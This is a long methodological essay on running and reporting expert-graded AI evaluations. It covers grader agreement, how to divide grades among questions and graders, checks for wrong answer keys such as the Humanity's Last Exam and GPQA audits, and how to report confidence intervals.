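The three graders hardly agreed on the emoji ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.014. Rating emojis is a matter of taste, so experts who check answers against a reference should agree much more.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to the same 200 questions, with a reference answer in view. Their average pairwise kappa on correctness was 0.61, but their alpha on the difficulty of the questions was only 0.21. Kappa and alpha are different measures, but the contrast suggests that agreement depends heavily on what graders are asked to judge, even when the graders and questions are the same.

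The systems also differed far more than in the emoji study. Their accuracy on the full set of 3,800 questions ranged from 17.8% to 66.0%, which implies a standard deviation between systems of at least 17 percentage points. With enough questions, a single physician would reach a G of 0.8 unless physicians' preferences for particular systems had a standard deviation above 8.5 points. Kappa doesn't show whether the preferences were that large, because it combines them with general strictness and random slips, but it seems unlikely when physicians are comparing short answers with a key.

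A high G for five very different systems is weak evidence that G would be high for two similar ones. S falls as the systems become more similar, but the graders' disagreements may stay the same. Anand therefore prefers the minimum detectable difference, which does not depend on S. In Anand's data, the interval for this difference was about ±7% of the estimate, while the interval for S was over ±100%.

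The emoji study is therefore a good warning about small panels, but 27 graders is not a sensible target for expert grading in general. Checking facts against an answer key probably needs far fewer. Comparing long reports or legal memos probably needs a number in between, since even professionals often disagree about which is better.

### More questions or more grades per question?

Suppose evaluators can afford a fixed number of grades. They can collect one grade on each of many questions or several grades on each of fewer. If m graders share the work equally and each question gets K grades, the average difference between two systems has

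variance = Q/n + P/m + E/(nK).

The letters now refer to the variances of score differences. For a fixed total of nK grades, the last term stays the same however evaluators divide them up. P/m depends only on how many graders take part. Increasing K leaves fewer questions and makes Q/n larger, so one grade per question is best if grading is the only cost.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, confirmed this using errors that professional translators had marked in the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. They simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They measured stability as the probability that, if two systems differed significantly in one study, a second study would rank them in the same order, for all such pairs at once. One rating on each of n documents consistently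 gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

They also found that the same translator should rate all the systems' versions of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning the versions without restriction. Steen and Markert found that one judgment per summary gave more statistical power than three when the total number of judgments was the same.

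Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be the best use of a fixed budget. But their simulated models do a different task, which is to predict how people would rate something, such as the offensiveness of a tweet. The score is the distance between a model's average response and the average human rating for each item.

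Noise affects this score differently because a distance cannot be negative. Suppose model A's responses match human ratings on average, while model B's are 0.1 too high, and individual human ratings and model responses each have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one rating and one response per item, the average distances are 0.339 for A and 0.348 for B, so noise hides almost all of the difference. More items would not fix this, because noise raises the average distance instead of canceling out. With 25 ratings and 25 responses per item, the average distances are 0.068 and 0.110, and the gap is more than four times as large.

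When Homan and colleagues counted only which model was closer on each item, more items became the better choice. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found a similar split for categorical ratings. When the score was agreement with the most common human answer, one or two ratings per item gave a significant result with the fewest total ratings on four of five sets of labels. When the score compared the full distributions of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240 ratings per item. On comments labelled for toxicity, the agreement score needed 2,500 ratings in total and the distribution score needed 1,000.

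*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) therefore advises choosing the metric first. For most expert-written sets, the score is an average of right answers or rubric points, so the results from translation and summaries are the better guide. Many grades per question make sense when the range of expert opinion is the reference, for example when a system should predict what share of doctors would send a patient to hospital.

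The studies also differ in what they count as a repeat of the evaluation. Homan and colleagues treat every rating as independent, as though a new person had given each one, so P does not enter their analysis. Riley and colleagues drew all their simulated studies from the same six or seven translators per language pair, so their results show how to use an existing pool of graders but not whether other translators would produce the same ranking.

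*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) measured the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, finding a significant difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For the average distance from human ratings, it took 1,000 instead of 500, and the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20.

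In another of their data sets, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, accounting for who gave each rating raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. In a fully crossed design like this one, getting more ratings per item requires more graders, so K and m are equal. Some of the apparent benefit of repeated ratings may therefore come from having more graders, which evaluators can also get by giving each grader different questions.

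### From a pilot to a plan

Messing recommends estimating the variance components in a small pilot before choosing the full design. For a comparison between two systems, evaluators can proceed as follows:

1. Have several graders score both systems' answers to the same questions, without knowing which system wrote which. Six graders and 20 questions are a reasonable minimum.
2. Subtract B's score from A's for each grader and question.
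3. Estimate Q, P and E from these differences with an analysis of variance. If some grades are missing, use a mixed model with random effects for questions and graders.
4. Put the estimates into the variance formula and compare the designs that the budget allows.

Suppose such a pilot uses rubric scores, and the mean squares are 2,169 for questions, 545 for graders and 225 for the residual, in squared percentage points. Then E is 225. Q is (2,169 − 225)/6, or 324, because each question has six grades. P is (545 − 225)/20, or 16, because each grader scored 20 questions. The standard deviation of graders' preferences for one system over the other is the square root of P, or 4 points.

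| Questions | Graders | Grades per question | Questions per grader | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 3.1 points | 8.8 points |
| 120 | 3 | 3 | 120 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | about 333 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 120 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 240 | 12 | 1 | 20 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

Each grade covers both systems' answers to a question. With 120 questions, dividing the work among twelve graders is more precise than having three graders each score everything, and it takes a third as many grades. It is also about as precise as using 1,000 questions with three graders. The figures for three graders are optimistic because the last column uses the normal multiplier of 2.80, which is too small for so few graders.

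If writers contributed several questions each, evaluators should also multiply Q/n by the design effect for the score differences.

The estimate of P is the weakest part of the plan. With six graders, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of their preferences runs from zero to about 12 points. At 12 points, the standard error for 120 questions and twelve graders would be 4.1 points instead of 2.4. Kishore's simulated example has a similarly wide interval, from 0.02 to 4.14, around an estimated variance of 0.08 between three models. Evaluators should therefore repeat the calculation with a pessimistic value of P, and should not use a single grader just because a small pilot estimated P at zero.

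When questions are expensive, a second grade on each may be worthwhile. If a question costs C to write and each grade costs c, the most efficient number of grades per question is

K = √((C/c) × E/Q).

If each question costs $177, as in LexRubric, and each grade costs an assumed $40, K is 1.75. For the same budget, collecting two grades per question instead of one would reduce the part of the standard error that comes from Q and E by only about 3%. The number of graders matters much more than the number of grades per question.

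For most comparisons of average scores, ten to fifteen graders, with one or two grades per question, is therefore a sensible starting point. Evaluators should assign questions at random among the graders qualified to judge them, with at least two graders for each major topic. Each grader should score every system's answer to their assigned questions. If graders have separate question sets of equal size, evaluators can calculate a t interval from each grader's average difference between systems, as with writers. If the sets overlap, or several graders score questions by the same writer, evaluators can use a mixed model to account for questions, graders and writers together.

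## Checking a finished reference set

A finished set can contain wrong reference answers or favour one system without anyone noticing. Evaluators can run four checks before publishing a score. The most expensive is having a second expert answer some of the questions. The other three mostly reuse existing answers and scores, if the evaluators recorded who wrote what.

### Have a second expert answer a sample

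Evaluators draw perhaps 40 of the 120 questions at random, and specialists in each topic answer them without seeing the reference answers. At ScholarQABench's 56 minutes per answer, this takes about 37 hours. For tasks as long as GDPval's, it would take 380 hours, so evaluators may have to use a smaller sample.

Hiding the reference matters because people who read it first may follow its reasoning. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes software for checking numbers in AI-written research papers. It reports that AI auditors who could see the recipe for calculating each number flagged 40 errors, and that auditors in a blind re-audit disagreed with 17 of them. In about 10 of the 17, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated the wrong quantity.

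*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) drew 400 of 6,913 items at random for three reviewers to check. Each reviewer reached a verdict before seeing the reference, the models' judgments or the other reviewers' answers. However, the reviewers had to assume that the labels on the original, unedited cases were correct. The annotators for *MisleadQA* (2026) passed 149 of 150 sampled items, but they also took the source facts as given, so they could not have found a wrong fact.

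MisleadQA also chose its sample without looking at any model's responses, which prevents a bias in the corrections. If evaluators check only the questions that system A got wrong, each correction can raise A's score but never lower it.

Even if the second experts agree with all 40 sampled keys, the 120-question set could still contain up to seven wrong ones at 95% confidence. If they check only 20 and agree with them all, it could contain up to 15. For a sample of n from a much larger set, the upper limit on the share of wrong keys is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *VeRA* (2026), which describes a way to generate new variants of mathematics problems, reports no errors in 209 variants, which gives a limit of 1.4%. Variants from one family share a program that calculates the answer, so their errors may occur together. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%. Errors may also occur together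 in questions by the same writer.

Suppose instead that the second experts disagree with 8 of the 40 keys. The Wilson interval for the disagreement rate is 10% to 35%, but some disagreements will be the second expert's mistakes. The writer and the second expert should compare their reasoning, and a third specialist should decide where they cannot agree. If more than one or two of the 40 keys turn out to be wrong, blind answers to the other 80 questions are worth paying for and would take another 75 hours.

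### Exchange the references

The second check is to score the same system answers again with different reference answers. Any change in the scores then comes from the references.

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, tried this on a data set for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. They scored human annotations, not model outputs. Two annotators had independently marked nearly every text. The project had combined their work into an official reference, and expert reviewers had marked a sample again from scratch. This gave two usable references for 2,628 prompts in six languages. The scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

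| | Official reference | Reviewers' reference | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 points (3.23 to 6.27) |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

The cause was an undocumented default rule. When the annotators disagreed and the project didn't send the text to a third person, it kept annotator A's labels 98.7% of the time. This happened on about a tenth of all prompts. The official reference was therefore partly a copy of annotator A's labels, which it was also used to score.

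Counting exact matches reveals the problem. The official reference matched A's labels on 83.4% of prompts and B's on 76.1%, whereas the reviewers' reference matched each of them on 70.5%. Anyone who has kept the individual answers can do this in minutes.

The effect may differ in size for language models, which usually don't supply part of the reference. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the self-scoring by using only prompts where the official reference matched neither annotator. A's lead disappeared, but there were only 135 such prompts, and the interval ran from −4.5 to 4.5 points. Hisada and colleagues' Japanese rubrics reversed the order of two models, which suggests that references can also affect comparisons between models.

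Evaluators should directly test how much the lead changes when the reference changes. In Hindi, annotator A led by 4.0 points under the official reference and trailed by 1.3 under the reviewers' reference. This change of 5.3 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 8.1, is the evidence that the reference mattered. Only the 4.0-point lead was significant, but that alone does not show an effect of the reference, because a significant result and a non-significant one can be almost equal.

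For a new set, evaluators can reuse the second experts' answers from the blind sample as references and need only grade both systems again. Suppose A leads B by three questions out of 40 under the original references and trails by one under the new ones. Switching references raised B relative to A on six questions, lowered it on two and made no difference on 32. A's lead fell by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −4 to 24. The same pattern across all 120 questions would give an interval of 2 to 18. With a sample of 40, evaluators can therefore detect only a very strong dependence on the references.

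If the change is clearly different from zero, or as large as the lead itself, evaluators should look at how the project chose between conflicting answers. If a default rule made the choice, specialists should settle those cases instead. If both references are defensible, evaluators should publish the lead under each.

Swapping one reference for the other cannot reveal a preference that both share. In Swedish, the reviewers' reference also favoured annotator A, and A's score hardly changed. The second set of answers must also be independent of the first. In 11 duplicated items, the reviewers' labels were an exact copy of one annotator's, and keeping some of these items made the ranking in Chinese appear to reverse.

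### Leave out one writer at a time

This check requires only computing time. Evaluators remove all of one writer's questions, recalculate the difference between the systems, put the questions back and repeat for the next writer.

In the invented example, A's net lead on each of the twelve writers' questions ranges from +5 to −2, and the total is nine. Without the +5 writer's questions, A leads by four questions out of 110, or 3.6 points. Without the −2 writer's questions, it leads by 10.0 points. A stays ahead whichever writer is removed, but one writer's questions account for over half of its lead.

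The twelve results also give a standard error, called the jackknife:

SE = √((k − 1)/k × Σ(lead without writer i − average of these leads)²).

With k = 12 writers, this is 5.8 points, exactly the clustered standard error after the small-sample correction. Leaving out writers therefore doesn't change the overall interval, but it helps identify whose questions to reread.

Some writer always has the largest effect, so evaluators need to know how large an effect chance would produce. They can shuffle the questions among the writers thousands of times and count how often at least one writer has a net lead of five or more for A. In this example it happens in about one shuffle in ten, which is a reason to look at the writer's questions but not to remove them.

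A result is bad if the lead changes sign when one writer is left out, or if the shuffles rarely produce an effect as large as one writer's. A second specialist should then answer all of that writer's questions blind. If the keys prove correct, the evaluators should keep the questions and report the range of leads. If the writer was the only one on a topic, A may be better at that topic, and the evaluators should commission questions on it from someone else.

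If all twelve writers follow the same national guideline, leaving out one writer at a time will not change the result. Evaluators should also leave out groups, such as everyone who trained in one country or works at one institution. The same calculation works for graders, as the emoji study showed.

### Look for systems that resemble the writers

A system may score well because its answers have the same length, style or origin as the references.

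To check whether graders favor longer answers, evaluators can shorten the longer system's answers and have them graded again, as Asai and colleagues did for 50 questions. A specialist should confirm that the short versions keep the important points. If they do and the system's lead mostly disappears, the graders were rewarding length. A correlation between length and score is easier to calculate but harder to interpret, because a longer answer may be better.

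Multiple-choice questions can also give away the answer through length. Running a program that always picks the shortest option tests for this in a few minutes. In *OMNIVCBENCH*, a test on figures from cell biology, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept each wrong option between 95% and 125% of the length of the right one. If the lengths were spread evenly over that range, the program would be right about 40% of the time on six-option questions, compared with 17% by chance.

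To check whether style affects the scores, someone other than the writer can paraphrase the references, and the evaluators can then score the systems against both versions. In the German translation study, paraphrasing the reference changed which system came first.

The hardest case is a reference that a writer drafted with a language model. Suppose the writers used a model from A's family for 60 of the 120 references and no model for the rest. A leads by seven questions on the drafted half and by two on the other, so its lead is 8.3 percentage points larger on the drafted half. The 95% interval for that difference is about −10 to 27 points, and detecting a true difference of this size with 80% power would take about 1,200 questions. Producing both kinds of reference for the same questions needs fewer questions, because their difficulty then cancels out.

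Li and colleagues randomly chose one of two models to draft each question and answer, so that no single model's style would dominate. The random choice also lets evaluators check whether a system scores higher on questions drafted by a related model. With about 3,000 right-or-wrong questions from each drafting model, they could detect an advantage of roughly 4 points.

If a related system has an advantage, the safest remedy is to have experts rewrite the drafted references without a model's help. If that costs too much, the evaluators can draft replacements with a model unrelated to any system in the comparison, or publish the related system's score separately with a warning.

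### What wrong keys do to a comparison

The damage depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose a tenth of the keys are wrong at random and no system gives the wrong answer in the key. A's true accuracy of 70% then appears as 63%, and B's 62.5% as 56.25%, so the gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 6.75. In general, a share e of such errors multiplies every gap by 1 − e. With a tenth of the keys wrong, detecting a true 10-point difference takes about 230 questions instead of 210, and a perfect system scores 90%.

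Errors that follow one writer's views are far more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the writer at +5 holds an outdated opinion, and on five questions the key agrees with A while B gives the correct answer. Correcting those keys lowers A from 84 right answers to 79 and raises B from 75 to 80, which puts B ahead. Five biased keys out of 120 have a larger effect than twelve random ones because each biased key changes the gap between A and B by two questions.

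### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA

The best-known dispute over wrong answer keys concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It is larger than most expert-written sets, with 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After the release, the makers paid people to report errors.

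In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab, used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The makers responded in the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Before the release, students from leading US universities fully solved two samples of 200 questions, and the makers revised the set after each round. Their final estimate is that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions. For a sample of 200, the interval is about 11% to 21%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed.

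The makers argue that a single reviewer often lacks crucial information, such as a decades-old paper. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to find in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These points are reasonable, but the makers' procedure included input from the question writers, who had received co-authorship and in some cases prizes of up to $5,000 for their questions. The true error rate in these subjects could plausibly lie between the makers' figure and FutureHouse's.

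*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. The team, from Alibaba, used outside experts and repeated answers from several leading models, and its own experts made the final decisions. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain did not all have wrong keys. The changes in the models' scores imply that the team altered the question or the key for about 26% of the text-only items.

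The corrections did not affect all models equally:

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Revised questions only, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 43.1% |

Correcting the errors narrowed Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. If the errors had been random and no model had matched them, the lead would have widened to about 9.6. The five models' scores on the corrected questions, shown in the last column, are also surprisingly close, ranging from 43% to 52%. Their overall results imply a wider range on the other questions, from about 24% to 48%.

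One likely reason is how the makers selected questions. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a correct answer counts as a failure when the key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of all questions. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Many of the faulty questions are easy, and even weaker models get them right once someone corrects the key.

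The other possible reason is that language models helped with the corrections. If the experts sometimes adopted an answer that several models agreed on, the corrected keys would favour models in general and could favour some more than others. Corrected sets therefore need the same check for source-model advantage as new ones.

Anyone who quotes an HLE score should say which version it comes from. Besides HLE-Verified, there is a smaller vetted set of biology and chemistry questions from FutureHouse, and HLE's makers have announced HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update regularly.

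Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built blind checking into *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Before release, other experts in the same field answered each question. Their answers matched the key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they later recognised as their own. Some of the remaining 26% may come from experts not knowing the answer to a very hard question, so it is not an error rate for the set. *GPQA* also has a "Diamond" subset of 198 questions, which fellow experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. Most developers now report scores on that subset.

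### When a disagreement is not an error

A key is wrong if it contradicts a source that both experts accept, or if the writer concedes a mistake after reading the other expert's reasoning. For example, one HLE chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, so it had no consistent solution, which is an error rather than a difference of opinion.

A disagreement is a legitimate second view if both experts still stand by their answers and can support them, for example by each citing a current guideline. A disagreement may also come from a gap in the question. Zhai and colleagues corrected an HLE question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The original key was "less than 1", because rounding on real hardware makes the two calculations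 differ slightly. The corrected key is exactly 1, which is right in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, so adding "ignoring rounding errors" to the question might be a better repair.

The available experts cannot resolve some disputes. Among the HLE questions that failed the first inspection, Zhai and colleagues judged over a third of the mathematics keys plainly wrong, but marked about two thirds to three quarters of the keys in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain.

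Dropping every disputed question changes what the set measures. Suppose experts dispute 24 of the 120 questions. A is right on 75 of the other 96 and B on 73, so dropping the disputed questions shrinks A's lead from 7.5 points to 2.1. The disputed keys may have unfairly favoured A, or A may really be better at difficult cases, where experts are also most likely to disagree. In the second case, dropping the disputed questions hides a real advantage.

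Strict agreement rules can remove many questions. Li and colleagues kept only questions that all three of their annotators approved. From their figures, the annotators unanimously rejected about 1,300 of 7,923 candidates, and split votes removed about 540 more. In HLE, removing every question with at least one dissenter would exclude many of those based on unpublished research, which its creators included on purpose.

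Evaluators should correct answer keys that are clearly wrong, add missing information to ambiguous questions and accept either answer where both are defensible. They can label unresolved questions and keep them in the set, as Zhai and colleagues did, and compare the systems with and without them. The people who make these decisions should not know which system would benefit. If the wording of a question changes, every system has to answer it again.

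## Reporting the result and its uncertainty

If the evaluators in the invented example published only the two scores and the number of questions, the best interval a reader could calculate for A's lead would be −4.4 to 19.4 points. The reader could not use the pairing of the two models' results, and would not know that twelve people wrote the questions or that one writer's questions account for over half of the lead.

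### What to publish

Readers need to know the number of questions, writers and graders, and how many questions each writer wrote, because the average per writer can mislead. If one specialist wrote 65 of the 120 questions and eleven others wrote five each, the average is still ten. But with unequal groups, the design effect depends on Σm²/Σm, where m is each writer's number of questions, which is 37.5 here. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 36.5 × 0.1, or 4.65, compared with 1.9 if each writer had written ten. The set then gives about as much precision as 26 independent questions, instead of 63.

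Evaluators should describe the writers and graders separately, including how they recruited each group, what fields the experts work in, where they trained and practise, and which tools they could use, including language models. They should also state who checked the answers and whether the checkers saw the originals first. A hospital can then judge whether the experts resemble its own staff. Evaluators should report pay and time limits too. James notes that flat-rate pay rewards speed over care, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

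An interval needs a label that states the method and the sources of variation it covers. *PaperCritic* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on 100 scientific papers, does this well. It describes its intervals as bootstrap intervals that cover variation from the choice of test papers, based on a single run, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Readers can infer that the intervals exclude run-to-run variation and any error by the language model that graded the reviews.

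When comparing two systems, evaluators should report the paired difference in scores with its confidence interval. Miller also suggests reporting the correlation between the two systems' scores, so that readers can calculate the standard error of the paired difference from each system's standard error.

The results of the checks belong next to the score. Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose publishing a "reference-sensitivity band", the upper end of the 95% interval for the largest change in a score when the reference changes. In their data the band was 6.3 points, larger than any lead one annotator had over the other. It was only 3.4 points when they used annotator B, whose labels the official reference copied less often. They chose the largest change after seeing the results, so they warn against using the band as a significance threshold. For comparing two systems, the change in the difference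 between their scores is more useful.

Finally, evaluators should release a data file with one row for each grade, containing the score and anonymous identifiers for the question, system, writer and grader, so that other people can try different methods. Kulshreshtha and colleagues had no such identifiers for their annotators, so "annotator A" may have been many people, and they could not separate differences in skill from differences in convention. Evaluators should also release the scoring code. In an earlier evaluation on the same benchmark, the "partial match" and "exact match" scores were identical in all 24 sets of results because the program searched only for exact text, a fault visible only in the code.

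Evaluators should also state which decisions they made before seeing the scores. *MERCI Cards* (2026) describes a reporting format for high-stakes uses, with pass marks set in advance so that nobody can choose one to fit the result. In the paper's example, which uses 18 AI-written reports, the team had not set any pass marks, and the card records this as a finding. With a pass mark of 0.80 on every dimension, the system would have failed on two of them.

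### How far practice falls short

Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, reviewed the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks. Only 15 stated any criteria for selecting annotators, a term that here includes people who wrote questions. Of the 29 that used annotators, 17 gave no demographic information, and none gave age, gender or ethnicity. For expert writing, field and training usually matter more, but only five papers gave the annotators' area of expertise and three their level of education. Reporting this takes little space. For example, the paper on BioASQ, a biomedical set, gives the kinds of European institution where its experts work and lists their research areas, such as psychiatry and cardiovascular endocrinology.

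*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review, reports mixed results. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers report it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
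| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training for the task | 18.7% |

The two reviews probably counted different things, which would explain why one gives 90.4% for recruitment and the other 15 papers out of 30. A paper that mentions "crowdworkers" reports a recruitment method without explaining which crowdworkers it accepted. Recruitment and expertise were also among the details on which human coders agreed least, so the two highest figures are less certain than they look. All the rates may be too high because the sample consists of papers whose titles or abstracts mention annotation.

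Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that papers describe annotators less fully when the annotators evaluate models than when they create data sets. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. A major group of language-processing conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, but reporting did not jump substantially that year, and progress slowed afterwards. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

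Benchmark papers also rarely report intervals. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of a narrow and very new field, found that 15 of 27 papers gave intervals or tests for their main results. The two reviews cover very different kinds of paper, so the higher figure is not evidence of a general improvement. At least seven papers in the second review also changed a design, metric or threshold after an evaluation. In one of them, repeatedly redesigning the inputs raised a correlation from 0.576 to 0.797. An ordinary interval around the final figure would not account for those repeated attempts.

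*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median benchmark among 635 has only three of the 28 documentation fields in its format (10.7%). This probably exaggerates the problem, because the software used found a detailed description for only 211 of the benchmarks. It most likely had no such description to read for the median benchmark, even if that benchmark's own paper was thorough.

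Software defaults may partly explain why intervals are missing. According to Arawjo, popular evaluation tools such as promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave did not calculate any uncertainty as of September 2026.

### Three laboratory reports

AI companies often use small expert-written tests to assess whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

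Each company used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two reports gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Readers need both to judge whether a model outperforms experts.

Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Scores on a set that small are also imprecise: 25 out of 33 would have a 95% Wilson interval of 59% to 87%.

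Reed and colleagues counted how many criteria each report met at least partly for its best-documented test. The counts were 11 of 20 for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No company stated concretely what evidence would overturn its report's conclusions. The companies have since replaced these models, so the findings may not apply to their current reports.

### What the existing norms leave out

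Existing norms cover parts of what a report needs. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reproduces the guidance on error bars from the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Under that guidance, researchers should state the sources of variation, the method and its assumptions, and avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the people who produced a language data set.

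| Norm | What it asks for | What it leaves out about writers |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's tables | Questions, clusters, standard errors, paired differences, correlations | Writers, unless evaluators treat each one as a cluster |
| NeurIPS guidance on error bars | Sources of variation, method, assumptions | People; its examples are data splits, random settings and runs |
| STREAM's summary checklist | Number of questions, origin of the grading criteria, graders and their agreement | A separate entry for the writers' number and background |
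| Data statements | Language and demographics of the people who produced and labelled the text | Questions per writer |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues' minimum list | Recruitment, expertise, training, pay, numbers of annotators and items | Items per annotator, permitted tools |

The statistical norms therefore cover little about the people who produce a reference set, and the norms for describing those people do not require the information needed to calculate a clustered interval. Evaluators can provide most of the missing information by adding two columns to Miller's format, one for the number of writers and one for the largest number of questions by any one writer.

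Miller prints standard errors in brackets under the scores. Intervals are better for small sets, because readers who double a standard error get an interval based on the normal approximation, which is unreliable at that size. Arawjo also prefers intervals, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

### A report on systems A and B

The table below reports the invented example in full, with a few added details about the experts. Each of the twelve graders marked both systems' answers to one writer's ten questions. The clustered interval therefore covers differences between graders as well as between writers, but it cannot separate the two.

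| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Questions | 120, each with one reference answer; one run per system at its usual settings |
| Writers | 12 specialists with 10 questions each, recruited through a professional society; all trained in one country; search engines allowed, language models not |
| Graders | 12 other specialists from the same country, who did not know which system wrote which answer |
| Checking | Other specialists answered 40 random questions without seeing the references and disagreed on 8; a third specialist found both answers defensible each time |
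| System A | 84 right, 70.0% (95% interval 56.3% to 80.9%) |
| System B | 75 right, 62.5% (48.7% to 74.6%) |
| Question by question | Both right 63, only A right 21, only B right 12, both wrong 24; correlation 0.39 |
| A's lead | 7.5 points (−5.2 to 20.2), from the twelve writers' average differences |
| Lead with one writer left out | 3.6 to 10.0 points |
| Lead under second references, 40 questions | Falls by 10 points (−4 to 24), from three questions ahead to one behind |
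| Lead under the neighbouring country's guideline | −12.5 points (72 right for A, 87 for B) |

The intervals for the single scores are Wilson intervals that assume a ρ of 0.1 among each writer's questions. Treating all 120 questions as independent would give an interval of ±9.3 points for the lead, and assuming a ρ of 0.1 for the differences widens it to about ±12.9. The interval in the table is almost as wide, at ±12.7, although the writers' actual results imply a ρ of only about 0.05. This is mostly because the t multiplier is larger with just twelve writers.

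The evaluators could write the following conclusions:

> System A gave the accepted answer to 84 of 120 questions and system B to 75. A's lead is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −5.2 to 20.2 that allows for the choice of questions, writers and graders. Because the interval includes zero, the test does not establish which system agrees more often with specialists trained in this country. A stays ahead when any one writer's questions are removed, but one writer's questions account for five of the nine in its lead. A second set of answers to 40 questions reduced the lead, though chance could explain the change. B would be well ahead under the neighbouring country's guideline, so buyers there should not rely on this result. A buyer in this country who must choose now has a slight reason to prefer A if the two systems cost the same.

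### Bias that no interval can include

The neighbouring guideline has its own row because the interval cannot account for it. Suppose the lead on each writer's questions is the sum of the true lead, a bias b shared by all twelve writers, and a deviation specific to that writer. The standard error depends only on how far the twelve leads lie from their average. The bias shifts every lead and the average by the same amount, so the interval is equally wide whether b is 0 or 20 points.

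James warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely and still amplify a shared bias, so high agreement among the writers does not rule out bias.

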